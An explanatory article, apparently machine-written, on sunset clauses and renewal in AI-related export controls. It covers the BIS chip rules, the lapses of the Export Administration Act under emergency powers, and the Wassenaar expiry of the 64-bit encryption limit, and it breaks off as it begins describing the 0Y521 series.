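# Sunset clauses and renewal politics in AI export controls

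## What a sunset clause is and where AI export controls get their authority

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Some expire on a fixed date unless renewed, while others last until repealed or rewritten. The United States has used both kinds for artificial intelligence, through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses.

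In January 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence to export, to any country except Canada, a narrow kind of software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite pictures and other geospatial imagery. BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) gave the control an end date of 6 January 2021. In October 2022 BIS began a much larger programme with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which covered advanced AI chips and computers containing them. BIS has rewritten the chip entry several times since. The version in its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has performance thresholds, destinations and exceptions, but no end date.

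The difference matters when officials do nothing. The software control would have expired after a year without a further decision, but BIS extended it for a second year, as Thompson Hine's *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software* (2021) describes. The chip controls continue until BIS or Congress changes them.

### Sunset, renewal, lapse and default

A sunset clause is a provision that ends a law, rule or power on a set date unless someone renews it. Renewal is a formal act that must be completed before the measure lapses.

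The default is what the law becomes if nobody acts by the expiry date. For the 2020 software, the default was EAR99, a class for items that are subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS writes and enforces, but are not on its control list. Most EAR99 items need no licence, so a lapse would have removed the licence requirement for most sales of the software, but not for sales to a company under separate restrictions, for example.

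Expiry can tighten export controls when the measure that expires is a pause. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) paused for one year a rule that extended its restrictions on blacklisted foreign organisations to companies in which they own at least half. BIS (2025) set the pause to end on 9 November 2026 "absent a future extension". Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025) explained to exporters that the licence requirements would return the next day. BIS has since moved the end of the pause to 10 January 2027, according to PRIA's *Closed-Door Talks on Exporting Cutting-Edge Tech*.

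### Five places for an expiry date

The date can sit at several levels of the law, and the level determines who can renew and what disappears.

| What carries the date | Who can renew it | Default if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| A statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | The powers that the statute grants end |
| An emergency declaration | The president | The emergency powers end, and rules with no other legal basis lose their footing |
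| A regulation | The agency that issued it | The rule ends, or the item drops into a less restricted class |
| A licence | BIS, usually after the exporter applies again | The permission ends and the licence requirement stays |
| The suspension of a regulation | The agency that ordered the pause | The paused rule takes effect again |

BIS gets its main powers, including those it uses to control AI chips, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Unlike earlier export control statutes, ECRA currently has no expiration date. It authorises the government to keep a list of controlled items and require licences for them. The government can also regulate exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Rules already in force when ECRA became law remain in effect until they are modified or revoked.

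The second row is less clear-cut because, before 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ran its controls for long stretches under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). That law lets a president regulate foreign transactions during a declared emergency, which the president must renew every year. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the most important recent change for chip sales to China, still lists IEEPA and a presidential notice of November 2025 among its legal authorities. But BIS names the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) as the authority under which it issued the rule, so the chip controls would probably survive if a president let the emergency lapse.

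BIS can still change the chip controls without much difficulty. ECRA exempts it from the usual requirements to publish a proposed rule, take comments and delay the rule's start, and the January 2026 revision took effect the day it was published. BIS can also leave a rule in print and decline to enforce it. It issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips, in January 2025, announced that May that it would not enforce it, and formally rescinded it only on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the resulting uncertainty about parts of the rule that had restated earlier BIS guidance. With an expiry date, exporters would at least have known when that uncertainty would end.

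### Four questions for each case

The cases in later sections differ in country, legal form and subject. The same four questions apply to each:

1. What exactly ends on the date?
2. Who must act to prevent it?
3. What must that actor show, if anything?
4. What is the law if nobody acts?

The 2020 software had a temporary classification that would end unless BIS extended it. BIS could do so only if the US government had proposed a shared control to the relevant international group, in this case the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which over 40 states agree on control lists by consensus. Without an extension, the software would default to EAR99. Of these features, the requirements for renewal vary most in kind, since some renewals require evidence or a diplomatic step and others require only a signature.

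### How an AI chip licence works

Answering the fourth question for a chip requires knowing how the controls normally work. An exporter first classifies the product by finding its Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), the code on the control list that determines which licence rules apply. Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, and the computers built around them fall under 4A090. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes these two entries, along with some related ones, as advanced AI chips and servers.

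The classification depends mostly on a number called total processing performance, or TPP. It combines how many calculations a chip can do per second with how long the numbers in those calculations are:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of "multiply-accumulate" steps, in trillions, that the chip can do per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers multiplied, and including it stops a designer from escaping the control by quoting the rate for a different format. A chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 600 × 8 = 4,800, the same as a chip that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, the highest counts. BIS ignores the faster rates that manufacturers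 sometimes advertise for "sparse" calculations, which skip zeros.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates a TPP of 12 million with about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, or roughly 16,000 per chip. That implies each chip performs about 1,000 trillion multiply-accumulate steps a second at 8 bits, since 2 × 1,000 × 8 = 16,000.

Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under paragraph 3A090.a, the stricter of the two tiers for processors. The H200's TPP is more than three times that threshold. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 also falls under 3A090.a if its "performance density", meaning TPP divided by the area of its logic dies in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more. At that TPP, this means a die of about 270 square millimetres or less. Paragraph 3A090.b covers some weaker or less dense chips. Chips not designed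 or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming machines, are outside both paragraphs if their TPP is below 4,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced this two-paragraph structure, replacing the criteria of the year before.

Next the exporter checks where the chip is going and who will use it. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), until November 2026 exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to send them anywhere if the customer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule of 19 November added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a licence requirement for the United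 Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities.

The same rule covers computing power that customers rent without receiving the chips. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, in any country, that gives companies from China and the other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The figure of 750 chips is based on this threshold.

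A licence requirement is only half of the control. The other half is licence review policy, the standard by which BIS and the other agencies judge an application. Under a "presumption of denial" they start from refusal. Under "case-by-case" review they weigh each application on its facts. In January 2026 BIS moved the H200 and comparable chips from the first standard to the second for exports from the United States to China and Macau. The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter must meet a list of conditions:

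- Exports may not delay orders from US customers or take factory capacity away from them.
- The total computing power of the model shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment, though it may work from samples.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely, and the chips may not go to military users.

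An H200 bound for Shanghai needs a licence under the new policy, as it did under the old one, but the exporter now has a better chance of getting it. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that firms are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. A control with no expiry date can therefore remain in force while its practical effect changes a great deal.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Issuance of licenses* limits an approved licence to the items, uses and parties in the application. The licence requirement stays in force throughout, so when the licence expires, the exporter needs a new one to keep exporting.

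Some restrictions depend on who the customer is. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence that BIS often refuses, and for many of them the requirement covers even ordinary items classified as EAR99. BIS made over 140 additions in a single round in December 2024, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*. If a sunset clause caused an ECCN entry to lapse, a listed company could therefore still need a licence for the same product.

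### Dates that are not sunsets

Export rules contain many dates, but most are not expiry dates. The label "interim final rule" is also misleading, because such a rule has full legal force while the agency takes comments, and being interim does not limit how long it lasts. BIS used the label for the chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023, and again for the rule of November 2026. Comments on the latest rule close on 19 January 2027, and the rule will remain in force even if BIS never replies to them.

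A delayed start date determines when a measure takes effect, not when it expires. BIS published one set of chip requirements on 16 January 2025 and gave companies until 31 January to comply with some of them. Transition deadlines similarly give companies time to adjust. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to obtain a licence, and the requirement continues after that. Chip designers in Taiwan and certain allied countries originally had until 13 April 2026 to apply for BIS approval if they wanted to keep vouching for the performance of their own chips. Govly's *Extension of Application Deadline for Approved Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status* (2026) records that BIS moved that deadline to 31 December 2026. Extending such a deadline only gives companies more time, although it can look like renewing a control.

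A review clause requires an official to reconsider a measure by a set date. The review may lead to repeal, but the measure stays in force if the official misses the date or reviews it without reaching a decision. A reporting duty is weaker still because it requires only information, not a decision. For instance, the November rule excuses some US-headquartered customers from the new country requirements on the condition that monthly reports are filed, but the rule itself stays in force with or without those reports.

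Bills can combine several of these devices. The AI OVERWATCH Act, described in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026), would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress 30 days before licensing certain chips for China, and would fix the bill's chip thresholds for at least 24 months. If Congress does not act within the 30 days, the department may issue the licence. After the 24 months, the thresholds remain law, but officials may change them.

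## The Export Administration Act, which expired while its controls continued

The Export Administration Act of 1979 was the main US law on dual-use exports until the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) replaced it in 2018. Congress let the Act expire six times, the last time for 17 years. Exporters still needed licences during these lapses, because each time a president declared a national emergency and ordered the Commerce Department to keep applying its regulations. When Congress wrote ECRA, it left out a general expiry date.

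### A temporary law by design

The 1979 Act descended from the Export Control Act of 1949, which Congress passed at the start of the Cold War. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2010 history, *The Export Administration Act*, Congress renewed the 1949 law seven times by 1965 with few changes, replaced it with a looser one in 1969, and rewrote that one in 1979. Each of these laws was temporary. Congress let the 1969 Act lapse for nine months from 1976, while the president kept the regulations in force under an older emergency law. The 1979 Act became law one day before the 1969 Act ran out, according to notes in the U.S. Code (2014).

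The executive branch asked for a permanent law in 1977. The House International Relations Committee refused, saying that "such important regulatory legislation should be periodically reviewed". In the same report, the committee explained that if the export law lapsed, a president could declare an emergency because of the lapse and continue the regulations under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which Congress was then writing. Judge Rogers (2003) quotes the passage in *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. United States Department of Commerce*. So when Congress put an expiry date in section 20 of the 1979 Act, it already had reason to think that letting the Act expire would not end the controls.

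Congress could extend the Act simply by changing the date, and it often did so late. Rogers counted six lapses by 2003.

| Lapse | Length | Order that continued the regulations | What ended the lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 1983 | About seven weeks | Executive Order 12444 | An extension into early 1984 |
| March 1984 to July 1985 | About 15 months | Executive Order 12470 | Amendments that moved the date to 1989, and Congress later moved it to 1990 |
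| September 1990 to March 1993 | About two and a half years | Executive Order 12730 | An extension to June 1994 |
| June to July 1994 | Four or five days | Executive Order 12923 | An extension to 20 August 1994 |
| August 1994 to November 2000 | Just over six years | Executive Order 12924 | A backdated extension to 20 August 2001 |
| August 2001 to August 2018 | 17 years | Executive Order 13222 | ECRA, which repealed most of the Act |

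The Congressional Research Service dates the first expiry to 1990, but presidents had already issued orders to cover the lapses of 1983 and 1984.

### Why Congress could not agree on a successor

Members of Congress who wanted to change the law disagreed about how. Some wanted fewer controls, to help American exporters, while others thought the loosening of the 1990s had already armed potential enemies. Each group had a reason to prefer the old law, whose controls continued under executive order, to the other group's bill.

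Much of the fight was about when the government should have to drop a control. The 1979 Act already had a "foreign availability" rule, which required the Commerce Department to drop a national security control if a controlled country could get a comparable product elsewhere in sufficient quantity, unless the president overruled the finding. The bills of 1999 and 2001 added a "mass market" test for goods sold in large volumes. Some members argued that this test would lift controls on sensitive technology wholesale. Several senators also wanted a guarantee that it would never apply to the technology in the hottest parts of jet engines.

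The House passed a rewrite of the Act in July 1996, but the Senate committee that received it held one hearing and took no further action. In 1999 the Senate Banking Committee approved a bill by 20 votes to 0, but objections from a few senators kept it from a vote of the full Senate. Congress came closest in 2001, when the Senate passed its bill by 85 to 14 on 6 September, about two weeks after the Act had expired. *Export Administration Act of 1979 Reauthorization* (Fergusson, Shuey and Elwell, 2003) recounts that a House committee had by then attached 35 amendments to the companion bill. The House Armed Services Committee added more the following March. The Bush administration wanted the Senate version, and the full House never voted. In *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. Department of Commerce* (2013), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed 11 bills introduced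 between 2001 and 2011 that would have revived the Act, none of which became law.

The fallback to emergency powers probably made lapses easier for Congress to tolerate. Representative Jonathan Bingham told a hearing in 1977 that emergency powers were one reason Congress had let the export law expire so often. Judge Hull cites the remark in *Times Publishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce* (2001). Bingham was talking about the 1969 Act and the older emergency law, so his remark is only indirect evidence about later lapses. But the two longest lapses did come last, after everyone had seen emergency powers work as a substitute. The end of the Cold War also fits the timing, since it removed the enemy both camps had agreed on.

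### How a president kept the regulations in force

The substitute took three steps:

1. The president declared a national emergency. IEEPA requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States.
2. The president ordered the Commerce Department to continue the regulations. George W. Bush did this with Executive Order 13222 on 17 August 2001, three days before the Act expired. The order told officials to carry out the Act's provisions "to the extent permitted by law".
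3. The president renewed the emergency every year. Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and sends it to Congress in the 90 days before.

The finding in the first step was odd because the threat had to be foreign, yet Congress's failure to renew an American law had triggered the emergency. Courts accepted this, partly because the 1977 committee report had described such a use of emergency powers.

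The yearly notice is easy to issue because it requires no vote and no evidence. In his August 2012 notice, Barack Obama gave one reason, that Congress had not renewed the Act. Congress can end an emergency against the president's wishes only by overriding a veto, so emergencies tend to last. Chief Justice John Roberts observed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in effect, the oldest dating from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago.

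Bush's emergency remains in effect even though ECRA repealed most of the 1979 Act. ECRA kept sections 11A, 11B and 11C, which provide for sanctions on foreign companies and people who break shared export controls, spread missile technology or help with chemical and biological weapons. It directs the president to carry out those sections through IEEPA, which requires a national emergency to be in effect. The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2025) gives this as the reason for renewal. The latest continuation, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2026), is dated 13 August 2026, four days before the emergency's anniversary.

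If a president did not issue the notice next August, those sanctions would lose their emergency basis, but the AI chip controls would remain. Another emergency renewed each August is more closely related to AI. Joe Biden declared it in 2023 as the basis for limits on American investment in Chinese AI, chip and quantum companies, and the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Advancement by Countries* (2026) renews it by the same kind of notice. It concerns investment, so its end would not lift any export controls either.

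### Foreign policy controls that expired every year

The 1979 Act allowed export controls for three purposes: national security, foreign policy, and protecting scarce supplies at home. Foreign policy controls had a separate, much shorter time limit, ending after a year unless the president extended them and reported to Congress. This category was wide, covering controls against terrorism, human rights abuses and the spread of weapons, controls for "regional stability", and restrictions based on who the customer was.

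The report had to do more than an emergency notice does. Under section 6 of the Act, the president had to state the purpose of a control and weigh five things:

- whether the control was likely to achieve its purpose, given what the target could buy elsewhere
- whether it fitted the rest of American foreign policy
- how other countries would react
- what it would cost American exporters
- whether the government could enforce it

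The president also had to consult industry and consider other ways of reaching the same goal. But the president decided whether these requirements had been met, and Congress did not have to approve the extension.

Officials dropped and loosened some controls in these years, but the documented cases came from deliberate rule changes rather than a missed renewal. Computers are the clearest example, and the closest to AI chips. At the time, BIS measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second, a forerunner of total processing performance. For one group of countries, it raised the licensing threshold from 2,000 in 1995 to 190,000 in January 2002. Applications to export computers and related hardware fell from more than 11,000 in 1993 to 14 in 2003. The Act was not in force for most of that decade, but Congress still passed a narrower law on the same machines in the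 defence bill for 1998. The law required the government to report to Congress and wait 60 days before raising the threshold.

The yearly expiration date for foreign policy controls was also weaker than it looks. The Congressional Research Service notes that most items on the control list had both a national security and a foreign policy control. If the foreign policy control had expired, the national security control would often have remained.

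The yearly rule would have affected advanced AI chips more directly. BIS controls them mainly for regional stability, which the 1979 Act counted as foreign policy. ECRA has no yearly expiry, but under the 1979 Act the president would have had to extend the chip controls every year and tell Congress how likely they were to work, including whether Chinese buyers could get comparable chips elsewhere.

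### What the lapses cost

The lapses changed almost nothing for an exporter who wanted to know whether a product needed a licence. In fiscal year 2008, seven years into the last lapse, BIS reviewed 21,213 applications, approved 84 per cent of them and refused 177. Companies could not use a lapse as a defence, either. Hull cites an appeals court that upheld criminal convictions for offences in April 1985, when the regulations rested on IEEPA alone, and another that upheld the regulations during the nine-month lapse that began in 1976. The lapses had more effect on BIS's investigators and lawyers, and on the companies that it punished.

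Penalties under IEEPA were at first lower than under the 1979 Act. Just before October 2007, IEEPA's maximum civil fine was $50,000, compared with $100,000 under the Act for violating a national security control. The gap was wider for criminal fines, which were capped at $50,000 under IEEPA but under the Act could reach $250,000 for an individual and $1 million or five times the value of the exports for a company. Congress then raised IEEPA's maximum penalties to $250,000 for civil violations and to $1 million and 20 years in prison for crimes, which mostly put them above those in the Act. Congress was therefore able to fix a defect in IEEPA six years into the lapse, even though it was unable to renew the Act.

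BIS's agents lost their police powers when the Act expired. They had to become special deputy US marshals to work as law enforcement officers, which the Congressional Research Service describes as a drain on limited resources. IEEPA also did not explicitly authorize enforcement of the Act's rules against joining foreign boycotts of friendly countries. Some critics argued that the United States looked foolish urging Russia, China and others to strengthen their export control laws when its own had expired. They may be right, though the effect is hard to measure.

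Violations committed before the Act expired could still be punished. A general US statute keeps an expired temporary law in force for that purpose, but it does not cover later conduct. An exporter who broke a time-limited AI control the day before it ended would therefore still be liable, unless Congress provided otherwise.

#### Secret licence data

The 1979 Act required the Commerce Department to keep licence applications confidential unless the secretary found that releasing them was in the national interest. IEEPA has no such rule. The Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records, lets an agency withhold records that another statute exempts from disclosure. Three groups of requesters asked courts whether an expired statute still qualifies for this exemption.

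Two Florida newspapers wanted the names of everyone with a licence to export to Cuba between 1996 and 1999. A federal judge in Tampa ordered their release in June 2000, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Export license holders no longer secret, court holds* (2000). Congress had left the controls without a statute for six years, but within five months of the order it moved the Act's expiry date from August 1994 to August 2001, which covered applications made in those six years. According to the California court, Congress passed the extension in response to the Tampa order, which threatened exporters' business secrets. Hull's court reversed that order in January 2001.

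The Wisconsin Project, a group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, asked the Commerce Department for applications to export to China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. An industry coalition supported the government, and Judge Rogers and one colleague ruled against the group in 2003. The majority reasoned that Congress had always wanted the data kept secret and had expected presidents to fill the gaps when the Act lapsed. Judge Raymond Randolph dissented, summing up the majority's position as "The statute has expired but its legislative history is good law." Randolph's reading fits the text better, since the Freedom of Information Act exemption requires a statute and an executive order is not one. The majority's reading better protected exporters, who had submitted their data on forms that promised confidentiality.

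The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, tried again in 2012 with a request about surveillance technology. BIS disclosed that it had handled 45 applications since 2006, approved 24 and denied none, but it withheld the applications themselves. In 2013 the California court held that the expired Act could not justify withholding them, and noted that Congress had not revived the Act as it had in 2000. Congress legislated again in December 2014. *Court opinion issued Nov. 6, 2015* (Blutstein, 2015) records that the appeals court then set the ruling aside because the new law appeared to revive the Act retroactively. The new law's secrecy provision had a term of four years.

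#### A penalty that nobody could appeal in the right court

In 2009 BIS fined Micei International, a Macedonian supplier of sporting and military goods, $126,000 and barred it from US exports for five years. The alleged violations dated from 2003, when the Act had already lapsed. Micei's lawyers argued that IEEPA gives BIS no power to bar a company from exports as a penalty, or to act against a foreign company at all. *Suit Claims BIS Lacks Legal Power to Impose Denial Orders* (2009), an article in the trade newsletter WTTL, warned that a win for Micei could deprive BIS of one of its strongest enforcement tools.

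The judges never reached that question because they doubted they could hear the case. BIS had told Micei to appeal directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, as the 1979 Act provided, but the section that gave the court this power had expired with the rest of the Act. In *Micei International v. Department of Commerce*, Judge Griffith (2010) held that only Congress can give a federal court jurisdiction, and that IEEPA does not let a president do it by executive order. The court sent the case to a lower court. BIS had deleted the faulty instruction from its regulations a month earlier, almost nine years after the Act expired.

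On the larger point, Griffith wrote only that IEEPA "might very well permit" a president to keep many of the export rules. The WTTL's *Authority to Use IEEPA to Enforce EAA Still Open Question* (2010) had described the judges' mood at the hearing in much the same way. After nine years of continuous use, BIS's power to bar companies was therefore still in some doubt. Companies also gained something from the lapse, because the 1979 Act had barred courts from reviewing most BIS decisions and IEEPA could not. Micei could therefore bring its challenge under the ordinary law on suing federal agencies.

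### Whether the tariff ruling weakens emergency export controls

The Supreme Court ruled on 20 February 2026 that IEEPA does not let a president impose tariffs. If presidents had misread the statute on imports, they might have misread it on exports too.

The wording of IEEPA makes that unlikely. The government had to base its tariffs on the single word "regulate". Export controls have a much more direct basis in the text, because IEEPA expressly lets a president "prevent or prohibit" exportation, and a licence requirement is a prohibition with exceptions. The majority described the powers IEEPA lists as ways to sanction foreign actors or control Americans engaged in foreign trade, and gave bans on transactions as examples. It also declined to define the full limits of the power over imports.

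Part of the reasoning concerned exports. The Constitution forbids taxing them, so if "regulate" included taxing, part of IEEPA would be unconstitutional. A president therefore cannot use IEEPA to put a duty on AI chips sold abroad, though this argument does not rule out banning the sale.

Roberts and two other justices also argued that a president needs clear permission from Congress to use a power of such economic and political weight. This part did not win a majority and does not bind other courts, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains. It would probably not affect export controls anyway. Those justices objected that no president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in almost 50 years, but presidents have used it to continue export regulations since 1983.

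The ruling may matter more for secondary provisions such as confidentiality. The majority read IEEPA closely and gave little weight to inferences from thin legislative history. Rogers relied on a committee report and decades of practice to keep licence data secret under a law that does not mention secrecy. If Congress let export controls fall back on IEEPA again, the licence requirements would be legally secure, but the confidentiality of applications would be easier to challenge than it was in 2003.

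### Why ECRA has no general expiry date

Congress passed ECRA in August 2018 as part of the annual defence bill, which also tightened screening of foreign investment. By then both parties were very worried about other countries acquiring American technology. Fergusson and Kerr (2021), in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, describe balancing security and competitiveness as a problem that had troubled Congress and the executive branch for decades. ECRA gave BIS permanent powers and left most of the balancing to officials.

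ECRA's contents suggest why permanence appealed. The act sets its own penalties, lets BIS agents make arrests, protects licence applications from disclosure, contains a new anti-boycott law, and rules out most court review under the general law on federal agencies. It addresses nearly every defect the Congressional Research Service listed in 2010. An expiry date would have put all these provisions at risk again at the next deadlock.

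The expiration date had also stopped prompting the regular reviews that the 1977 committee wanted from Congress. After the 1985 amendments, Congress went 33 years without completing a general overhaul, and several of its extensions changed only the date. A deadline puts little pressure on anyone to bargain when a president can keep the rules in force without Congress.

The committee still had a point, because ECRA never expires and BIS can therefore tighten or loosen the AI chip rules for years without Congress having to vote. Members who dislike the result have to pass a new law, probably over a veto. Congress kept expiry dates in some narrower statutes, such as the Iran Sanctions Act, and bills now before it would add fixed-term AI chip restrictions to ECRA. An expiry date on one restriction is less risky than one on the whole statute, because BIS keeps its general power to require a licence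 for the same chip when the restriction ends, and no president has to declare an emergency to fill the gap.

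## Two software controls with expiry dates: encryption in 1998 and geospatial AI in 2020

An expiry date can also apply to a single restriction, as it did with two controls on software. In December 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement limited exports of mass-market encryption software for two years, and in December 2000 they dropped the limit. In January 2020 BIS imposed a one-year control on geospatial AI software. It extended the control twice, and its published regulations show no third extension. Renewing the encryption limit would have required 33 governments to agree, whereas extending the geospatial control for a fourth year would have required a finding by one American official.

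### The 64-bit limit on mass-market encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key's length in bits is a rough measure of the encryption's strength, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A 64-bit key has 256 times as many possible values as a 56-bit key. In the 1990s companies wanted strong encryption for online commerce, while American officials worried that terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide their communications.

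The Wassenaar control lists, which members implement through their own export laws, had covered encryption since the group began in 1996. But a general exemption for software sold to the public let members allow exports of mass-market encryption programs with keys of any length. The *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) from the Bureau of Export Administration, BIS's predecessor, called this exemption a loophole.

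At a meeting in Vienna on 2 and 3 December 1998, the members replaced this exemption with a "Cryptography Note". The text is in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *WA-LIST (99) 1* (1999). A product escaped control if it met five conditions:

1. Shops or other sellers offered it to the general public from stock, without restriction.
2. The user could not easily change how it encrypted data.
3. The user could install it without much help from the supplier.
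4. It did not use a "symmetric" algorithm, in which the same key locks and unlocks the data, with a key longer than 64 bits.
5. The exporter's government could get the details on request, to check the other four conditions.

The change tightened the rules for software, since programs with longer keys lost their exemption, and loosened them for hardware, which the old exemption had not covered. Members put an expiry date only on the tightening. The 64-bit condition, "as it applies to 'software'", was valid until 3 December 2000, and renewing it would require unanimous consent. Without renewal, mass-market software would again be exempt at any key length, while the 64-bit limit on hardware would stay.

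The expiry date probably made agreement easier, because governments that disagreed could each present the result as a success. *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar* (Kuner, 1998) translates a German ministry's announcement that the limit would lapse after two years "unless renewed by general agreement". The ministry added that some states had failed to win special treatment for "key recovery", in which users deposit their keys with the government. American officials described the same deal as the result of their own two-year effort to update encryption controls. Canada's *Notice to Exporters* (Department of Foreign Affairs and International Trade, 1998) also announced the two-year term. It promised a general permit for mass-market software with keys of up to 128 bits, which would soon let Canadian companies export well above the new limit.

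Engineers disliked the limit from the start. Two bodies that oversee internet standards wrote in the IAB's *1998 Statements on Cryptography* (1998) that they "deplore" the changes.

### How the consensus rule works for and against renewal

Wassenaar members change their lists by consensus at a plenary meeting each December, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2015. This rule makes an ordinary control hard to remove, because one government can block the change. An expiry date reverses the effect, because one government can then end the control by refusing to agree to its renewal.

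Opponents of the encryption limit noticed this early. *Re* (Harris, 2001), a post to a cryptography mailing list, reproduces a message from mid-1999. Its writer predicted that Germany would refuse to renew and asked what opponents could do in the remaining year and a half "to ensure consent is nowhere near unanimous".

Renewal was still possible under the unanimity rule. Four entries on the 1999 list had expiry dates in late 2000, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of the changes made to the List of Dual-Use Goods* (2000) records what members did with them at their plenary in Bratislava on 30 November and 1 December.

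| Entry | Expiry date | Decision at the December 2000 plenary |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit limit for mass-market encryption software | 3 December 2000 | Deleted, for hardware as well |
| Certain "expert systems" software | 1 November 2000 | Deleted |
| Machine tools | 5 December 2000 | Extended for one year |
| Technology for diamond-like carbon | 1 December 2000 | Extended for one year |

The control on diamond-like carbon had already outlasted one expiry date, November 1999, which was set in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statements of Understanding and Validity Notes* from the 1998 list. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *WA-LIST (00) 1* (2000) sets out the conditions of the machine tool extension. Members had to look for better technical criteria as a high priority, and they ruled out another extension. A government that doubts a control can use its veto to get terms like these without ending the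 control at once.

The expert systems entry was an early control on AI. Expert systems draw conclusions by applying rules that people have written, and the entry covered those whose rules could depend on time. The entry's expiry date fell four weeks before the plenary opened, so the control had already expired by its own terms when members deleted it. The same list controlled "neural computers" without an expiry date, and members did not change that entry in 2000.

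Members could also put an expiry date on an exemption. In 2000 they adopted new exemptions for some radio equipment, valid for about a year. If members could not agree to renew these, the 1998 exemptions would return. A government that preferred the older rules could therefore restore them by withholding consent. The European Union's sanctions on Russia also require unanimous renewal, but without it the restrictions end.

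### Why members dropped the encryption limit

Members deleted the encryption limit two days before it would have expired, and went further than expiry would have by freeing hardware too. In their public statement, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Wassenaar Agreement Meeting* (2000), they announced a number of list amendments without explaining this one. Harris learned of the deletion almost two months later by checking Wassenaar's website.

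American policy had loosened considerably in the meantime. From January 2000 US companies could export encryption of any strength to most non-government buyers without a licence, once officials had reviewed the product. In October the government removed the 30-day wait for exports to the European Union and eight other countries. According to the Bureau of Export Administration, officials processed 1,094 licence applications for encryption in fiscal year 2000, approving 842 and denying nine. The United States had pressed hardest for the limit but no longer had much reason to defend it, and members might well have dropped it even without a deadline.

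Some evidence suggests that the deadline mattered. Members had also promised to review the general encryption threshold, which was 56 bits for products outside the mass-market exemption, by the same day in December 2000, but that threshold was not set to expire. They deleted the promise and left the threshold unchanged. But mass-market software was also the hardest kind to control, which could explain the difference, and promises to review sometimes did lead to changes. Members had made one about the performance threshold for computers, and at the same plenary they raised that threshold from 6,500 to 28,000 million theoretical operations per second.

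American exporters had to wait longer for the benefit, because BIS changed its own rules only in June 2002, 18 months after the plenary (*Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations*, 2002). Companies could then send mass-market products with keys above 64 bits to most countries without a licence, but first had to submit them for a 30-day review. When a Wassenaar control ends, members may drop their own controls but do not have to. After Wassenaar removed some aviation control software and technology from its list in 2012, BIS continued to control them on its own (*Wassenaar Arrangement 2012 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2013).

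### The 0Y521 series, a temporary class for new technology

Waiting for Wassenaar can leave a new technology uncontrolled for years. In April 2012 BIS created a temporary class for such cases, called the 0Y521 series, in its Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2012). The "Y" stands for a letter that depends on the product, so 0A521 covers equipment, 0C521 materials and 0D521 software. The procedure has four stages:

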